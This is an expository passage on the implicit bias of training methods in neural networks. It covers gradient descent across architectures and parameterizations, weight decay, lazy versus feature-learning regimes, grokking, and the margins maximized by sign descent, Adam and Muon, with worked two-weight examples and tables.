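Gradient descent can also favor different solutions in two standard types of network that express the same functions. A convolutional layer slides a filter over its input and applies the same weights at every position, whereas a fully connected layer has a separate weight for every connection. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) studies networks of both types without activation functions, using convolutional filters as wide as the input. Both types can then express exactly the linear functions of the input.

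They trained the networks to separate two classes with the exponential loss, e^(−y·f(x)), where y is −1 or 1. As with cross-entropy, the weights keep growing after the network has classified every example correctly, so only their direction can converge. The theorems assume that the loss goes to zero and that the weights and gradients converge in direction.

Fully connected networks with one output converge to the linear classifier with the largest margin, whatever their depth. Training the linear function's weights directly gives the same classifier. Convolutional networks with L layers behave differently. If β is the linear function's weight vector and β̂_k are its Fourier coefficients, which measure how strongly each frequency is present in β, the relevant penalty is

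Σ_k |β̂_k|^(2/L)

With two layers, training finds the classifier that minimizes this sum while keeping every training example at least a fixed margin from the boundary. With more layers, the penalty gets closer to counting the non-zero frequencies. The theorem then guarantees only that training reaches a stationary point of the penalty, which may not be the minimum.

Convolving two patterns multiplies their Fourier coefficients, so each β̂_k is a product of L numbers, one per layer, and the network is a diagonal linear network in frequency space. When L numbers have a product of size b, the sum of their squares is smallest if each has size b^(1/L), which gives a sum of L·b^(2/L).

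The table gives the smallest sum of squared weights for two linear functions of four inputs. One depends only on the first input, and the other multiplies each input by ½ and adds the results. Both have a Euclidean norm of 1.

| Network | Depth | One input: (1, 0, 0, 0) | All inputs: (½, ½, ½, ½) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Diagonal | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Convolutional | 2 | 4 | 2 |
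| Fully connected | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Diagonal | 4 | 4 | 11.3 |
| Convolutional | 4 | 11.3 | 4 |

Gradient descent is not biased toward either function in the fully connected network. In the diagonal network, it is biased toward the function that depends on a single input. In the convolutional network, it is biased toward the function that treats all inputs alike, because that function contains only one frequency while the other contains all four. Greater depth strengthens both biases.

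In the two-weight example, the frequencies are (w1 + w2)/√2 and (w1 − w2)/√2. The solution that minimizes the sum of their absolute values is (1.67, 1.67), whose second frequency is zero. A two-layer convolutional network trained from very small initial weights approaches this solution and predicts 1.67 for the input (2, −1). A two-layer fully connected network approaches (1, 2) and predicts 0, and the diagonal network approaches (0, 2.5) and predicts −2.5.

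The theorems don't cover practical convolutional networks, which have narrow filters, many channels and non-linear activations, though Gunasekar and colleagues expect these networks to have a related preference. The result for fully connected networks also depends on having a single output. With several outputs, the linear function is a matrix that two layers factorize, and the preference is related to the nuclear norm.

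### Neither architecture nor optimizer alone

In these examples, plain gradient descent favors small Euclidean norms in one parameterization, sparse weights in another and sparse frequencies in a third, even though the model can express the same functions in every case. So neither the update rule nor the set of expressible functions explains the preference. Razin and Cohen attribute implicit regularization to the combination of an optimizer and a model.

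Parameterization also affects the prior over functions, so some of its influence would remain without gradient descent. If u and v are standard Gaussians, the density of w = u² − v² peaks sharply at zero and falls off roughly as e^(−|w|/2). Guess and check is therefore also more likely to find solutions with a small sum of absolute values, though individual draws still spread along the line.

Parameterization can affect the prior and gradient descent differently. In the very wide two-layer factorizations that Alexander and colleagues studied, gradient descent favors low rank but random sampling doesn't. An experiment that only samples random weights would miss this preference, even though the preference depends on how the network is built.

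### Where weight decay agrees and where it differs

Weight decay adds a multiple λ of the sum of squared trainable weights to the loss. Its effect on the function also depends on the parameterization. The smallest value of u² + v² for which u² − v² = w is |w|, so weight decay on u and v penalizes the absolute values of the weights w. With λ = 0.1, the two-weight example ends at (0, 2.475) if none of the four trainable numbers starts at zero. This is close to the solution that gradient flow finds from a very small start. With weight decay, the start doesn't have to be small, but a small training error remains.

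For a product of two matrices, weight decay similarly penalizes the nuclear norm. The 2018 theorems connect the explicit and implicit preferences more generally for classification with the exponential loss. When the linear function is a homogeneous polynomial in the trainable weights, as in all the networks in the table, gradient descent converges in direction to a stationary point of the sum of squared weights at a fixed margin. Very weak weight decay also favors a small sum of squared weights at a fixed margin, but the two preferences don't match exactly because a stationary point may not be the minimum.

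With squared error, very weak weight decay and gradient flow without it can lead to completely different solutions. In Razin and Cohen's 2 × 2 example, the solution that weight decay favors has x = 0, while gradient flow sends x to infinity from half of the random starts. The two can also differ at greater depths. In a diagonal network with three layers, weight decay penalizes Σ|w_i|^(2/3), which favors sparse solutions more strongly than the sum of absolute values does. But Arora and colleagues proved that, for commuting measurements, gradient flow from a vanishingly small initialization minimizes the nuclear norm at every depth. They also noted that with three or more factors, no penalty added to the loss can exactly reproduce the path of the product matrix.

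Low-rank weights in a trained network are weak evidence of an implicit bias if the training included weight decay. *The Gradient Does Not See Rank* (2026) cites Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), who attribute the low-rank bias specifically to weight decay. The 2026 paper also reports only a weak tendency towards low rank in a model that passes a matrix of internal signals back to itself as it reasons. In three training runs, that matrix had ranks of 4, 12 and 13. This doesn't contradict the results on factorization, because a preference for low-rank weights does not by itself imply low-rank signals.

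### Attention as a factorization

Language models contain a widely used matrix factorization. An attention layer decides how much each token should draw on the others by computing a score for each pair of tokens. If x_i and x_j are the vectors for two tokens, the score is proportional to

x_iᵀ·W_Q·W_Kᵀ·x_j

where W_Q and W_K are the query and key matrices. The scores depend only on the product W_Q·W_Kᵀ, so one could train that product directly as a single matrix. Training the two factors separately gives gradient descent a different preference. *Phase Transitions in Attention* summarizes earlier results for one-layer attention, in which separate training favors a product with a small nuclear norm, while direct training favors a small Frobenius norm.

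*Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* (2025) compares standard query-key training with direct training of the attention matrix under a Frobenius penalty. If tokens have d dimensions and the true attention matrix has a rank p much smaller than d, the factorized model needs a number of examples proportional to d·p, while the direct model needs a number proportional to d². With d = 1,000 and p = 10, the direct model needs about 100 times as many examples, ignoring constants. This advantage depends on the target having low rank. Because the theory uses explicit penalties, it shows how much a preference for low rank can reduce the number of examples needed, but not that gradient descent alone would produce that preference.

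*Phase Transitions in Attention* finds a related preference in the prior. When the entries of the query and key matrices are Gaussian, the prior on their product acts like a Frobenius penalty on small singular values and like a nuclear-norm penalty on large ones. If the key dimension (the number of columns in W_Q and W_K) is much larger than the token dimension, typical singular values fall in the Frobenius range, and theorists can safely treat the product as a single matrix. Many theoretical papers make this simplification, but it fails when the two dimensions are similar. In most language models, the key dimension of each attention head is much smaller than the token dimension, which also caps the rank of the product.

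## What does the scale of initialization decide?

In the difference-of-squares model, gradient flow ends near the sparse solution (0, 2.5) when all the trainable numbers start very close to zero. Larger starting values lead to other points on the line w1 + 2·w2 = 5. If every u and v starts at α, the solution is

w_i = 2α²·sinh(x_i·s)

Here sinh(z) is (e^z − e^(−z))/2, and s takes whatever value makes the weights fit the training example. Solving for s at four values of α gives these results:

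| Starting value α | w1 | w2 | Prediction for (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 2.04 | −0.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 2.42 | −2.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.016 | 2.49 | −2.46 |

For small z, sinh(z) is close to z. When α is large, a small s is enough to fit the example, so the weights are proportional to the inputs, as they are when gradient descent trains w1 and w2 directly. When α is small, s has to be large, and because sinh(z) grows exponentially for large z, the larger input gets a disproportionately large weight.

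Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) proved in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* that this holds for any number of weights and examples, provided that training reaches zero error. As α falls, the solution shifts from the one with the smallest Euclidean norm to the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. This shift can determine whether the model generalizes. If only r of the d true weights are non-zero, the number of examples needed is proportional to d for the first solution but only to r·log d for the second.

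The minimum-norm end is much easier to reach. In the example, α = 3 already gives (0.999, 2.001), whereas getting close to the sparse solution can require an exponentially small α. If the training input were (1, 1.1), w1 would shrink only as α^0.18, so making w1 ten times smaller would require making α about 300,000 times smaller. A very small α also slows training. Woodworth and colleagues found that in deeper models, with three or more factors per weight, α no longer has to be exponentially small.

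The relative sizes of the starting values matter too, but only when α isn't tiny. If u1 and v1 start twice as large as u2 and v2, the solution for large α moves from (1, 2) to (2.5, 1.25), while the solution in the limit of small α is still (0, 2.5).

### When a network acts like a linear model

With α = 10, training hardly changes the trainable numbers. For example, u2 goes from 10 to 10.05. With α = 0.01, it grows from 0.01 to about 1.58. When the weights θ stay this close to their starting values θ0, a straight-line approximation describes the network's output well:

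f(θ, x) ≈ f(θ0, x) + ∇f(θ0, x)·(θ − θ0)

This is a linear model in θ. Its features are the entries of the gradient ∇f(θ0, x), which can be complicated functions of the input x but don't change during training. Gradient descent therefore finds the solution closest to θ0, as it does in linear regression. This is the lazy regime. In the feature-learning regime, the gradient changes substantially as the network learns.

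The neural tangent kernel follows from the same approximation. Suppose the network's output on a training input x′ is too low by r. A gradient step of size η on that example changes the weights by η·r·∇f(θ, x′). The output on another input x then changes by about η·r·Θ(x, x′), where

Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(θ, x)·∇f(θ, x′)

In the lazy regime, Θ keeps its starting value, so the architecture and the initialization fix in advance how learning about one input affects the others. For the difference-of-squares model,

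Θ(x, x′) = 4·Σ_i (u_i² + v_i²)·x_i·x′_i

With α = 10, both sums u_i² + v_i² start at 200 and barely change during training. With α = 0.01, they start at 0.0002 and end at about 0.016 and 2.49. The kernel then weights the second input almost 160 times as much as the first, although it weighted them equally before training.

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, gave a simple test for laziness. To remove an error of size e, the weights have to move a distance of about e/‖∇f‖. Over that distance, the gradient changes by up to ‖∇²f‖·e/‖∇f‖, where ∇²f is the matrix of second derivatives. As a fraction of the original gradient, the change is

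κ = e·‖∇²f‖ / ‖∇f‖²

Training is lazy if κ is much less than one, and it may also be lazy when κ is large. In the two-weight example, e = 5, ‖∇²f‖ = 4 and ‖∇f‖² = 40α², so κ = 1/(2α²), which is 0.005 for α = 10 and 5,000 for α = 0.01.

Multiplying a network's output by c multiplies both ∇f and ∇²f by c, so κ falls as 1/c. This requires the output to start near zero, because otherwise the initial error grows too. Chizat and colleagues ensure this by subtracting the network's initial output, and the example does so by starting u and v at equal values. Scaling the output this way can make almost any model lazy, however few weights it has. In a ReLU network without bias terms, large initial weights have the same effect as a large output scale.

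### Width, learning rates and the balance between layers

Wide networks can become lazy without large outputs. Chizat and colleagues considered a network with one hidden layer of m randomly initialized units whose contributions it adds up and multiplies by a factor a. They showed that κ is at most of the order of

1/√m + 1/(m·a)

Standard initialization corresponds roughly to a = 1/√m. κ then shrinks as the network gets wider, which is why Lee and colleagues found that very wide networks behave like linear models. With a = 1/m, the second term stays constant, and the units can keep changing at any width. In experiments with a small target network, the test error rose with width when a = 1/√m and stayed fairly close to zero when a = 1/m.

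Yang and Hu extended this analysis to deep networks in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) by varying how each layer's multiplier, initial weights and learning rate scale with width. *On the Parameterization of Second-Order Optimization Effective Towards the Infinite Width* (2023) summarizes the criterion for feature learning, which is that training changes the signals in the hidden layers by an amount that doesn't shrink as the width grows. In the lazy regime, that change goes to zero. Yang and Hu proved that exactly one stable scaling, the maximal update parametrization, changes every layer as much as possible while also giving the output layer the largest stable initial weights. Lazy training therefore results from how people scale wide networks rather than from width itself.

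The balance between layers also matters. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, solved the training dynamics of a network with a single linear unit, f(x) = a·(b·x), where a is a number and b a vector. If the two layers have learning rates η_a and η_b, the quantity

δ = η_b·a² − η_a·‖b‖²

stays constant throughout training. When δ is large and positive, b does most of the learning, and when it is large and negative, a does. Changing a layer's learning rate can therefore have a similar effect to rescaling the layers.

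Three starting points for the two-weight example show the difference, using equal learning rates:

- From a = 10 and b = (0, 0), training moves b slightly and ends at w = (1, 2).
- From a = 0 and b = (10, 0), training mostly changes a. The result is about (4.98, 0.01), because b still points almost entirely along the first input.
- From a = 0.1 and b = (0.1, 0), both layers grow and b turns towards (1, 2). The result is about (1.12, 1.94).

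Training is lazy from both unbalanced starts, but the learned functions are very different because the fixed features differ. The small balanced start leads to feature learning. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) finds a similar effect in diagonal linear networks, where enough imbalance between layers pushes training towards the lazy regime even at a very small overall scale.

In ReLU networks, by contrast, Kunin and colleagues found that an imbalance that makes the earlier layers learn faster can speed up feature learning. One likely reason is that moving the first layer's weights also changes which inputs activate each unit. They measured feature learning by kernel distance, which is one minus the cosine similarity between the tangent kernels at two points in training. This distance stays near zero in the lazy regime. In their experiments, the same imbalance also reduced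 the data needed to learn a hierarchical task.

### Accuracy in the two regimes

The table compares test accuracy for networks trained in the usual way and in the lazy regime. Chizat and colleagues made the CIFAR-10 networks lazy by multiplying their outputs by ten million. Woodworth and colleagues multiplied the initial weights of the MNIST network by 50 or more.

| Network | Data | Usual training | Lazy training |
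|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, widened | CIFAR-10 | 89.7% | 61.7% |
| ResNet-18, widened | CIFAR-10 | 91.0% | 56.7% |
| One hidden layer of 5,000 ReLU units | MNIST | 98.6% | 97.6% |

The CIFAR-10 results probably exaggerate how much lazy training hurts accuracy. The lazy networks never fit the training data, reaching only 61.0% and 55.0% accuracy on it. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to a linear problem that gradient descent solves very slowly. Other methods with fixed features did far better, including one based on random features that reached 84.2%. A linearized convolutional network with a specially designed architecture reached 77.4% without data augmentation.

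The MNIST comparison is cleaner because every network fit the training set perfectly. Large initial weights raised the test error from about 1.4% to 2.4%, close to the 2.7% that Woodworth and colleagues got by training only the output layer. Standard initialization was just barely on the better side of the transition. They suggest that this scale is a good choice, since smaller weights make optimization harder and larger ones prevent feature learning.

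Lazy training can also be as accurate as ordinary training. Mingard and colleagues compared the two on classifying MNIST digits as even or odd, and samples from the neural tangent kernel were at least as accurate as networks trained with SGD, so feature learning gave no visible advantage on this task.

Whether features need to change depends on how well the starting ones suit the target. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, tested this by using eigenvectors of the starting kernel as labels, ranked from easiest to hardest for the kernel to fit. With the first eigenvector, test error fell together with training error. With the seventieth, the network first fit the training data and only much later did well on the test data, and with the hundredth it never generalized.

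### Grokking as a late change of regime

This late generalization is called grokking, which Power and colleagues discovered in 2022 in small transformers trained on modular arithmetic. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, reproduced it in a ReLU network with one hidden layer. They trained the network to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 97, using 40% of all possible pairs. It reached 100% training accuracy within a million steps, while its test accuracy was still near chance. After about ten times as many steps, the test accuracy jumped to 100%. Larger initial weights or weaker weight decay delayed the jump.

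The two-weight example can reproduce this pattern. Suppose α starts at 10 and weight decay shrinks every u and v at a small rate λ. The product u_i·v_i then falls as α²·e^(−2λt), while the ratio u_i/v_i changes only in response to the training error. Apart from a small training error, the solution at time t is therefore the one for a starting α of α·e^(−λt). The weights quickly reach (1, 2) and then follow the rows of the first table downward. They pass (0.92, 2.04) at about t = 2.3/λ and (0.16, 2.42) at about t = 4.6/λ, and the training error stays close to zero throughout.

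If the true weights are (0, 2.5), test error stays high for a long time and then drops. The drop looks more sudden when the starting values are larger. Starting from α = 1,000,000, the weights stay close to (1, 2) until about t = 13.8/λ, but the move from (0.92, 2.04) to (0.16, 2.42) still takes only 2.3/λ.

Lyu and colleagues proved a general version for smooth networks in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. Until just before time (ln α)/λ, the network computes the same function as a lazy one. Soon afterwards, it reaches a stationary point of the problem of minimizing the weight norm (for regression) or maximizing the margin (for classification). They tested this by training the difference-of-squares model to classify 256 examples, each with 100,000 inputs, only three of which mattered. The model fit the data early but generalized only after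 the transition.

The late solution isn't always better. If the true weights in the two-weight example are (1, 2), the same transition makes the predictions worse. Lyu and colleagues built a classification task of this kind, in which the lazy solution scored 100% on test data and further training reduced the score to nearly 50%. They called this "misgrokking".

Networks can also leave the lazy regime without weight decay. Kumar and colleagues observed grokking with plain gradient descent and no weight decay, in networks whose weight norm increased during training. They also removed the delay on MNIST and in a one-layer transformer by lowering the output scale, without changing the size of the initial weights. They concluded that large initial weights cause grokking by making training lazy. *Position* (2025), a position paper on linear networks, lists larger targets and smaller initial weights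 as further ways to remove the delay. In the two-weight example, only the ratio of the target to α² matters, so multiplying the target by 100 has the same effect as dividing α by 10.

Researchers still dispute how much weight decay contributes to grokking. In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) proved that when the weight decay coefficient λ is very small, training first follows the path it would take without weight decay. At a time of order 1/λ, the weights start to drift through the set of solutions towards smaller norms. They wrote that, as far as they knew, grokking could not occur in regression without weight decay. But Kumar and colleagues reported grokking in a regression task with no weight decay.

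The two results may be compatible, because Boursier and colleagues consider networks that have already fit the data exactly. With squared error, the gradient is then zero, so the weights stop changing. Kumar and colleagues describe the early fit in their experiments as imperfect, so some error remained to drive feature learning. Classification losses such as cross-entropy never reach zero, so training can continue without weight decay. In the experiments of Lyu and colleagues, networks trained without weight decay did eventually generalize, but gradually. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still describes the causal link between weight norm and delayed generalization as unclear.

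### Grokking as slow movement towards large volumes

*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* explains the delay in terms of the volume of weight space. It trained one-layer transformers on half of all pairs in arithmetic modulo 67, then used a version of the Wang-Landau method to estimate the volume at each combination of training loss and test accuracy.

At low training loss, the weights that generalize filled far more volume than those that only memorize, and no region of unusually small volume lay between the two groups as a barrier to training. This contradicts an earlier theory that grokking resembles a first-order phase transition, such as freezing, where a system has to get over a barrier. The study instead compares the delay before generalization to the slow settling of glass after rapid cooling. An optimizer that lowers the training loss quickly can end up at a memorizing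 solution where the gradients are very small, so it takes a long time to reach the more common solutions that generalize.

Two further experiments support this account. Fixing the weight norm at 30 removed most of the delay between fitting and generalizing, and the training path then stayed close to the solutions with the largest volume. The researchers also built an optimizer called WanD, which adds random noise and avoids levels of training loss it has already visited often. WanD learned modular addition in about 2,000 steps, roughly as many as AdamW (Adam with weight decay), but with almost no delay. The weight norm rose to about 175 during training, so the network didn't need small weights to generalize.

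If this account is right, grokking is evidence for the architecture position, because the prior favors the function that generalizes and the optimizer only delays finding it. On a third arithmetic task, which networks could not learn through ordinary training, the solutions with the largest volume did not generalize either.

The volume account is compatible with a change from lazy to feature-learning training, since laziness could keep the weights near memorizing solutions. But the two accounts don't always predict the same outcome. Leaving the lazy regime can make a network worse, as misgrokking shows, whereas moving towards larger volumes helps only when those volumes belong to better functions. The volume measurements cover only modular arithmetic in one-layer transformers. They also depend on the limits the researchers set for each layer's weights, since the volume would otherwise be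 infinite.

### The same prior with different results

Peleg and Hein's experiments showed that rescaling the layers of a ReLU network changes what SGD finds. It doesn't change what guess and check finds, because the predicted classes stay the same. Lyu and colleagues used the same property to rule out the explanation that weight norm affects grokking by changing what the network can express, since a network with large weights can represent exactly the same classifiers as one with small weights.

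Rescaling the weights also leaves the prior over classifiers unchanged, whether it changes their overall size or the balance between layers. Size and balance both affect gradient descent, because they determine how much the network's features change during training.

In the MNIST experiment by Woodworth and colleagues, networks that started with large weights made about 70% more errors, even though the prior over classifiers was the same at every initial scale, leaving aside bias terms. This is hard to reconcile with the pure architecture position, because SGD can't match the same posterior at two scales where it finds different functions. However, the update rule was also the same at every scale, apart from a separately tuned learning rate, so the difference came from where training started.

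The lazy networks in that experiment achieved almost 99% of the improvement over chance, even though their features hardly changed from their random starting values. On MNIST, then, the architecture and random weights account for most of the performance, and feature learning removes about two fifths of the remaining errors.

This way of holding the prior fixed works only when the outputs are predicted classes and the activation function is one like ReLU. In a tanh network, larger weights make complex functions more likely, so rescaling changes the prior too. The same is true in regression, where the size of the output matters. In the difference-of-squares model, multiplying random values of u and v by ten multiplies w by 100. This changes both the functions that guess and check finds and the regime in which gradient descent trains.

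## When does the choice of optimizer change the learned function?

Two optimizers can start from the same weights, fit the same data perfectly and still learn different functions, because they turn the same gradient into different steps. Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its entry in the gradient. Sign descent, a simplified version of Adam, moves every weight by the same amount, whatever the size of its entry. In the example with two weights, sign descent from zero raises w1 and w2 together until w1 + 2·w2 = 5, so it ends at (5/3, 5/3), while gradient descent ends at (1, 2). A third method changes only the weight with the largest gradient entry and ends at (0, 2.5), as the search without gradients did.

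All three are forms of steepest descent, which takes the step that lowers the loss fastest among all steps of a given size. If g is the gradient, the direction of the step is the v that maximizes

−g·v, subject to ‖v‖ ≤ 1

The methods differ in the norm they use to measure the size of a step. With the Euclidean norm, the best direction is −g, where g is the gradient. With the max-norm, the size of a step is its largest entry in absolute value, so moving the other weights just as far doesn't increase it, and the best direction is −sign(g). If the size is the sum of the absolute values, the best step changes only the weight whose gradient is largest in absolute value.

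| Size of a step | Method | Solution | Prediction for (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length | Gradient descent | (1, 2) | 0 |
| Largest entry | Sign descent | (1.67, 1.67) | 1.67 |
| Sum of absolute values | Steepest weight only | (0, 2.5) | −2.5 |

Each of these solutions is also the smallest in its method's own norm, but Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) showed in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* that this isn't true in general. They fitted three weights to two examples with squared error, using a method whose norm lies between the Euclidean norm and the sum of absolute values. The solution depended on the step size, and even with infinitely small steps it did not have the smallest norm. Gradient descent from zero does reach the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm, at any step size that lets the model fit the data, with or without minibatches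 and momentum.

### Each method has its own margin

Theorems about classification are more general. With cross-entropy or exponential loss, the weights never stop growing, so the question is which direction they grow in. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, answered it for linear classifiers trained by gradient descent. They assumed that some linear classifier gets every training example right, that the loss has an exponential tail and that the step size is small enough. After t steps, the weights are then

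w(t) = ŵ·log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ points in the direction with the largest Euclidean margin. The remainder ρ(t) grows no faster than log log t, so the starting weights eventually stop mattering.

The margin appears because each example contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to e^(−y·f(x)). An example with y·f(x) = 10 contributes about 150 times as much as one with y·f(x) = 15. As the weights grow, the examples closest to the decision boundary dominate the gradient, and the weight vector becomes a combination of those examples. Such a combination defines the classifier with the largest margin.

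The weights approach this direction very slowly. The loss falls as 1/t, but the distance from the final direction typically falls only as 1/log t, so halving that distance can mean training for a million steps instead of a thousand. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this is why further training can improve a classifier whose training loss is already tiny. An ordinary training run may therefore stop far from the limit the theorem describes.

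Gunasekar and colleagues extended the result to steepest descent in any norm. With exponential loss and small enough steps, each method maximizes the margin measured in its own norm:

max over ‖w‖ ≤ 1 of min_n y_n·(w·x_n)

Suppose the only training example is (1, 2), with the label +1. The weights grow in the direction (1, 2) under gradient descent, (1, 1) under sign descent and (0, 1) if each step changes only the weight with the largest gradient. All three classifiers label the training example correctly. But the input (2, −1) lies on the boundary for the first, in the positive class for the second and in the negative class for the third.

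AdaGrad, for example, has no fixed norm of this kind. It divides each gradient entry by the square root of the sum of that entry's past squared values. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that these sums stay bounded, so the first steps permanently affect how fast each weight changes relative to the others. The final direction can therefore depend on the starting point and the step size.

Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification*, proved similar results for more than two classes. The weights then form a matrix, which allows norms based on singular values as well as on individual entries. They cover spectral descent, for example, which measures a step by its spectral norm, or largest singular value. The table shows how quickly the gap between the current margin and the largest possible one shrinks with the number of steps,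 t.

| Method | Norm that defines the margin | Size of the gap | Step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Euclidean | 1/log t | Constant and small |
| Sign descent | Largest entry | log t / √t | Proportional to 1/√t |
| Spectral descent | Largest singular value | log t / √t | Proportional to 1/√t |
| Adam without its stability constant | Largest entry | About t^(−1/3) | Proportional to t^(−2/3) |

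The faster rates come from rescaling the steps, not from the choice of norm. Plain gradient descent's steps shrink with the gradient, while the other methods rescale theirs. With rescaled steps, gradient descent also closes its own gap at a rate of about 1/√t.

### Adam's two limits

Adam keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of its square. Its update is

w ← w − η·m/(√v + ε)

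where η is the step size and ε is a small stability constant, 10^(−8) by default, that prevents division by zero. With no averaging and ε = 0, the update is sign descent.

Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, proved that Adam with ε = 0 maximizes the max-norm margin of a linear classifier. They assumed full-batch training, step sizes that shrink to zero but have an infinite sum, an average for v at least as long as the one for m, and no zero entries in the initial gradient. Wang and colleagues had earlier proved that Adam with a positive ε maximizes the Euclidean margin instead. The two results are compatible because the effect of ε depends on the size of the gradient. While the gradient is much larger than ε, dividing by √v leaves little more than its sign, but once the gradient is much smaller than ε, Adam in effect divides by ε and behaves like gradient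 descent.

The regression example shows both behaviors. Take the simplified update g/(|g| + ε) with infinitely small steps, starting from zero and using half the squared error as the loss. Solving the equations for w1 and w2 gives a final difference of

w2 − w1 = (ε/6)·ln(1 + 6/ε)

| ε | Solution | Prediction for (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^(−8) | (1.67, 1.67) | 1.67 |
| 1 | (1.45, 1.77) | 1.13 |
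| 10 | (1.14, 1.93) | 0.36 |
| 100 | (1.02, 1.99) | 0.05 |

At the default value, ε makes almost no difference here, because the model has fitted the example to within about 10^(−8) by the time the gradient is as small as ε. But in separable classification, the gradient keeps shrinking while the weights keep growing, so even a tiny ε eventually matters.

Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, worked out how long this takes. They used step sizes proportional to (t + 1)^(−a), with a between 1/3 and 1. Adam's updates become gradient-like after a number of steps proportional to

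(log(1/ε))^(1/(1−a))

With the default ε and a = 1/2, that is about 340 times a constant. At this point the classifier's max-norm margin is still nearly the largest possible. Bringing its Euclidean margin close to the maximum takes about ε^(−c/(1−a)) steps, where c is an undetermined positive number. If c were 1/2, this would be 10^8 steps.

The second stage takes so long because the weight vector already has a length of order log(1/ε) when the updates change. Changing its direction noticeably requires a movement of similar size. Under gradient-like updates, the distance moved grows only as the logarithm of the sum of the step sizes, so that sum has to reach some power of 1/ε.

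Fan and colleagues saw the same two phases in experiments but describe the time needed to reach the second as unrealistically long. For linear classifiers, the result with ε = 0 therefore usually better predicts what full-batch Adam learns in practice. If training continues long enough, the shift to the second phase can improve or worsen test accuracy, so it can look like grokking or its reverse.

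These results depend on full-batch training. Suppose one weight has a gradient of 1 on every example, while another has a gradient of 10 on one example in ten and 0 on the rest. Both gradients average 1, so full-batch Adam moves the weights equally. If Adam instead processes one example at a time and averages the squared gradients over many steps, it divides the first weight's gradient by 1 and the second's by √10, so the second weight moves about a third as fast. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which single-example Adam converges to the largest Euclidean margin, even without ε. On other datasets, it maximizes a margin whose norm depends on the data. Signum, which takes the sign of an averaged gradient, maximizes the max-norm margin at any batch size.

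### Muon in theory and as implemented

Muon is a newer optimizer for weight matrices that has attracted attention for training large language models. If the gradient matrix is G = UΣVᵀ, where Σ contains the singular values, idealized Muon without momentum moves the weights along −UVᵀ. This update replaces every non-zero singular value with 1, which makes it spectral descent. *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data*, a later version of the work by Fan and colleagues, proves that Muon maximizes the spectral-norm margin even with momentum.

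Computing UVᵀ exactly is slow, so the standard implementation approximates it. It divides the gradient by its Frobenius norm plus a constant ε = 10^(−7), then applies a polynomial five times to push the singular values towards 1. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) proved that this approximation changes the solution Muon reaches. With a fixed number of polynomial steps and a positive ε, Muon ends at the largest Frobenius margin on separable data, as gradient descent does.

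The cause is similar to Adam's. Close to zero, the polynomial multiplies a singular value by about 3.44, so five applications multiply it by about 485. When the gradient is tiny compared with ε, all its singular values fall in this range, and the update is a multiple of the gradient. With the default settings, this requires a gradient norm well below 2 × 10^(−10). Language models in ordinary pretraining have much larger gradients because their loss stays well above zero.

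Wu and colleagues illustrate the different limits with one training example, the 2 × 2 matrix with 2 and 1 on the diagonal. Gradient descent makes the first diagonal weight twice the second, and exact spectral descent makes them equal. Without ε, five steps of the standard polynomial produce a ratio of first to second weight between 5/9 and 3/4. This matches neither margin and gives the weaker direction the larger weight. With a simpler polynomial, Wu and colleagues recover the spectral margin by increasing the number of polynomial steps with the logarithm of training time.

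These proofs cover only full-batch training of linear classifiers. Related results for some neural networks guarantee only a stationary point of the margin problem.

### Step size and minibatch noise

Step size affects the learned function when some solutions are too sharply curved for gradient descent to stay at them. On a loss ½h·z², a step of size η changes z to (1 − ηh)·z, which shrinks only if h is below 2/η. In the two-weight example, the loss has the same curvature at every solution, so this condition doesn't favor any of them. In the difference-of-squares model, the curvature at a solution is at least

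4·(|w1| + 4·|w2|)

which is 36 at (1, 2) and 40 at (0, 2.5). With a step size of 0.053, gradient descent can't settle where the curvature is above 37.7. This rules out every solution with w2 above about 2.22, including the sparse one that small steps approach from a small start. Larger steps can therefore work against sparsity.

Minibatch noise has the opposite effect in this model, because it acts like a smaller starting value. In the continuous-time analysis by Pesme and colleagues, the effective starting value for a weight whose input has an average squared value of h is

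α_eff = α·exp(−2γ·h·∫ L dt)

Here γ is the step size and the integral adds up the training loss over time. If γ = 0.1, h = 1 and the integral is 10, a starting value of 0.1 acts like 0.014. In the two-weight table for different starting values, a change of that size would lower w1 from 0.16 to about 0.02. The bias is stronger when the loss falls slowly, because the noise then lasts longer. SGD and full-batch training both reach zero loss here, so the difference is between two solutions that fit the training data exactly. Pesme and colleagues expect this difference to disappear in the lazy regime.

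*SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues, 2023) reports a related effect in practical networks. Large steps kept the training loss from falling for a while, and during this period the noise moved the networks towards sparser features. Lowering the step size afterwards let the networks fit the data. Longer periods at a large step size generally gave sparser features and better test accuracy.

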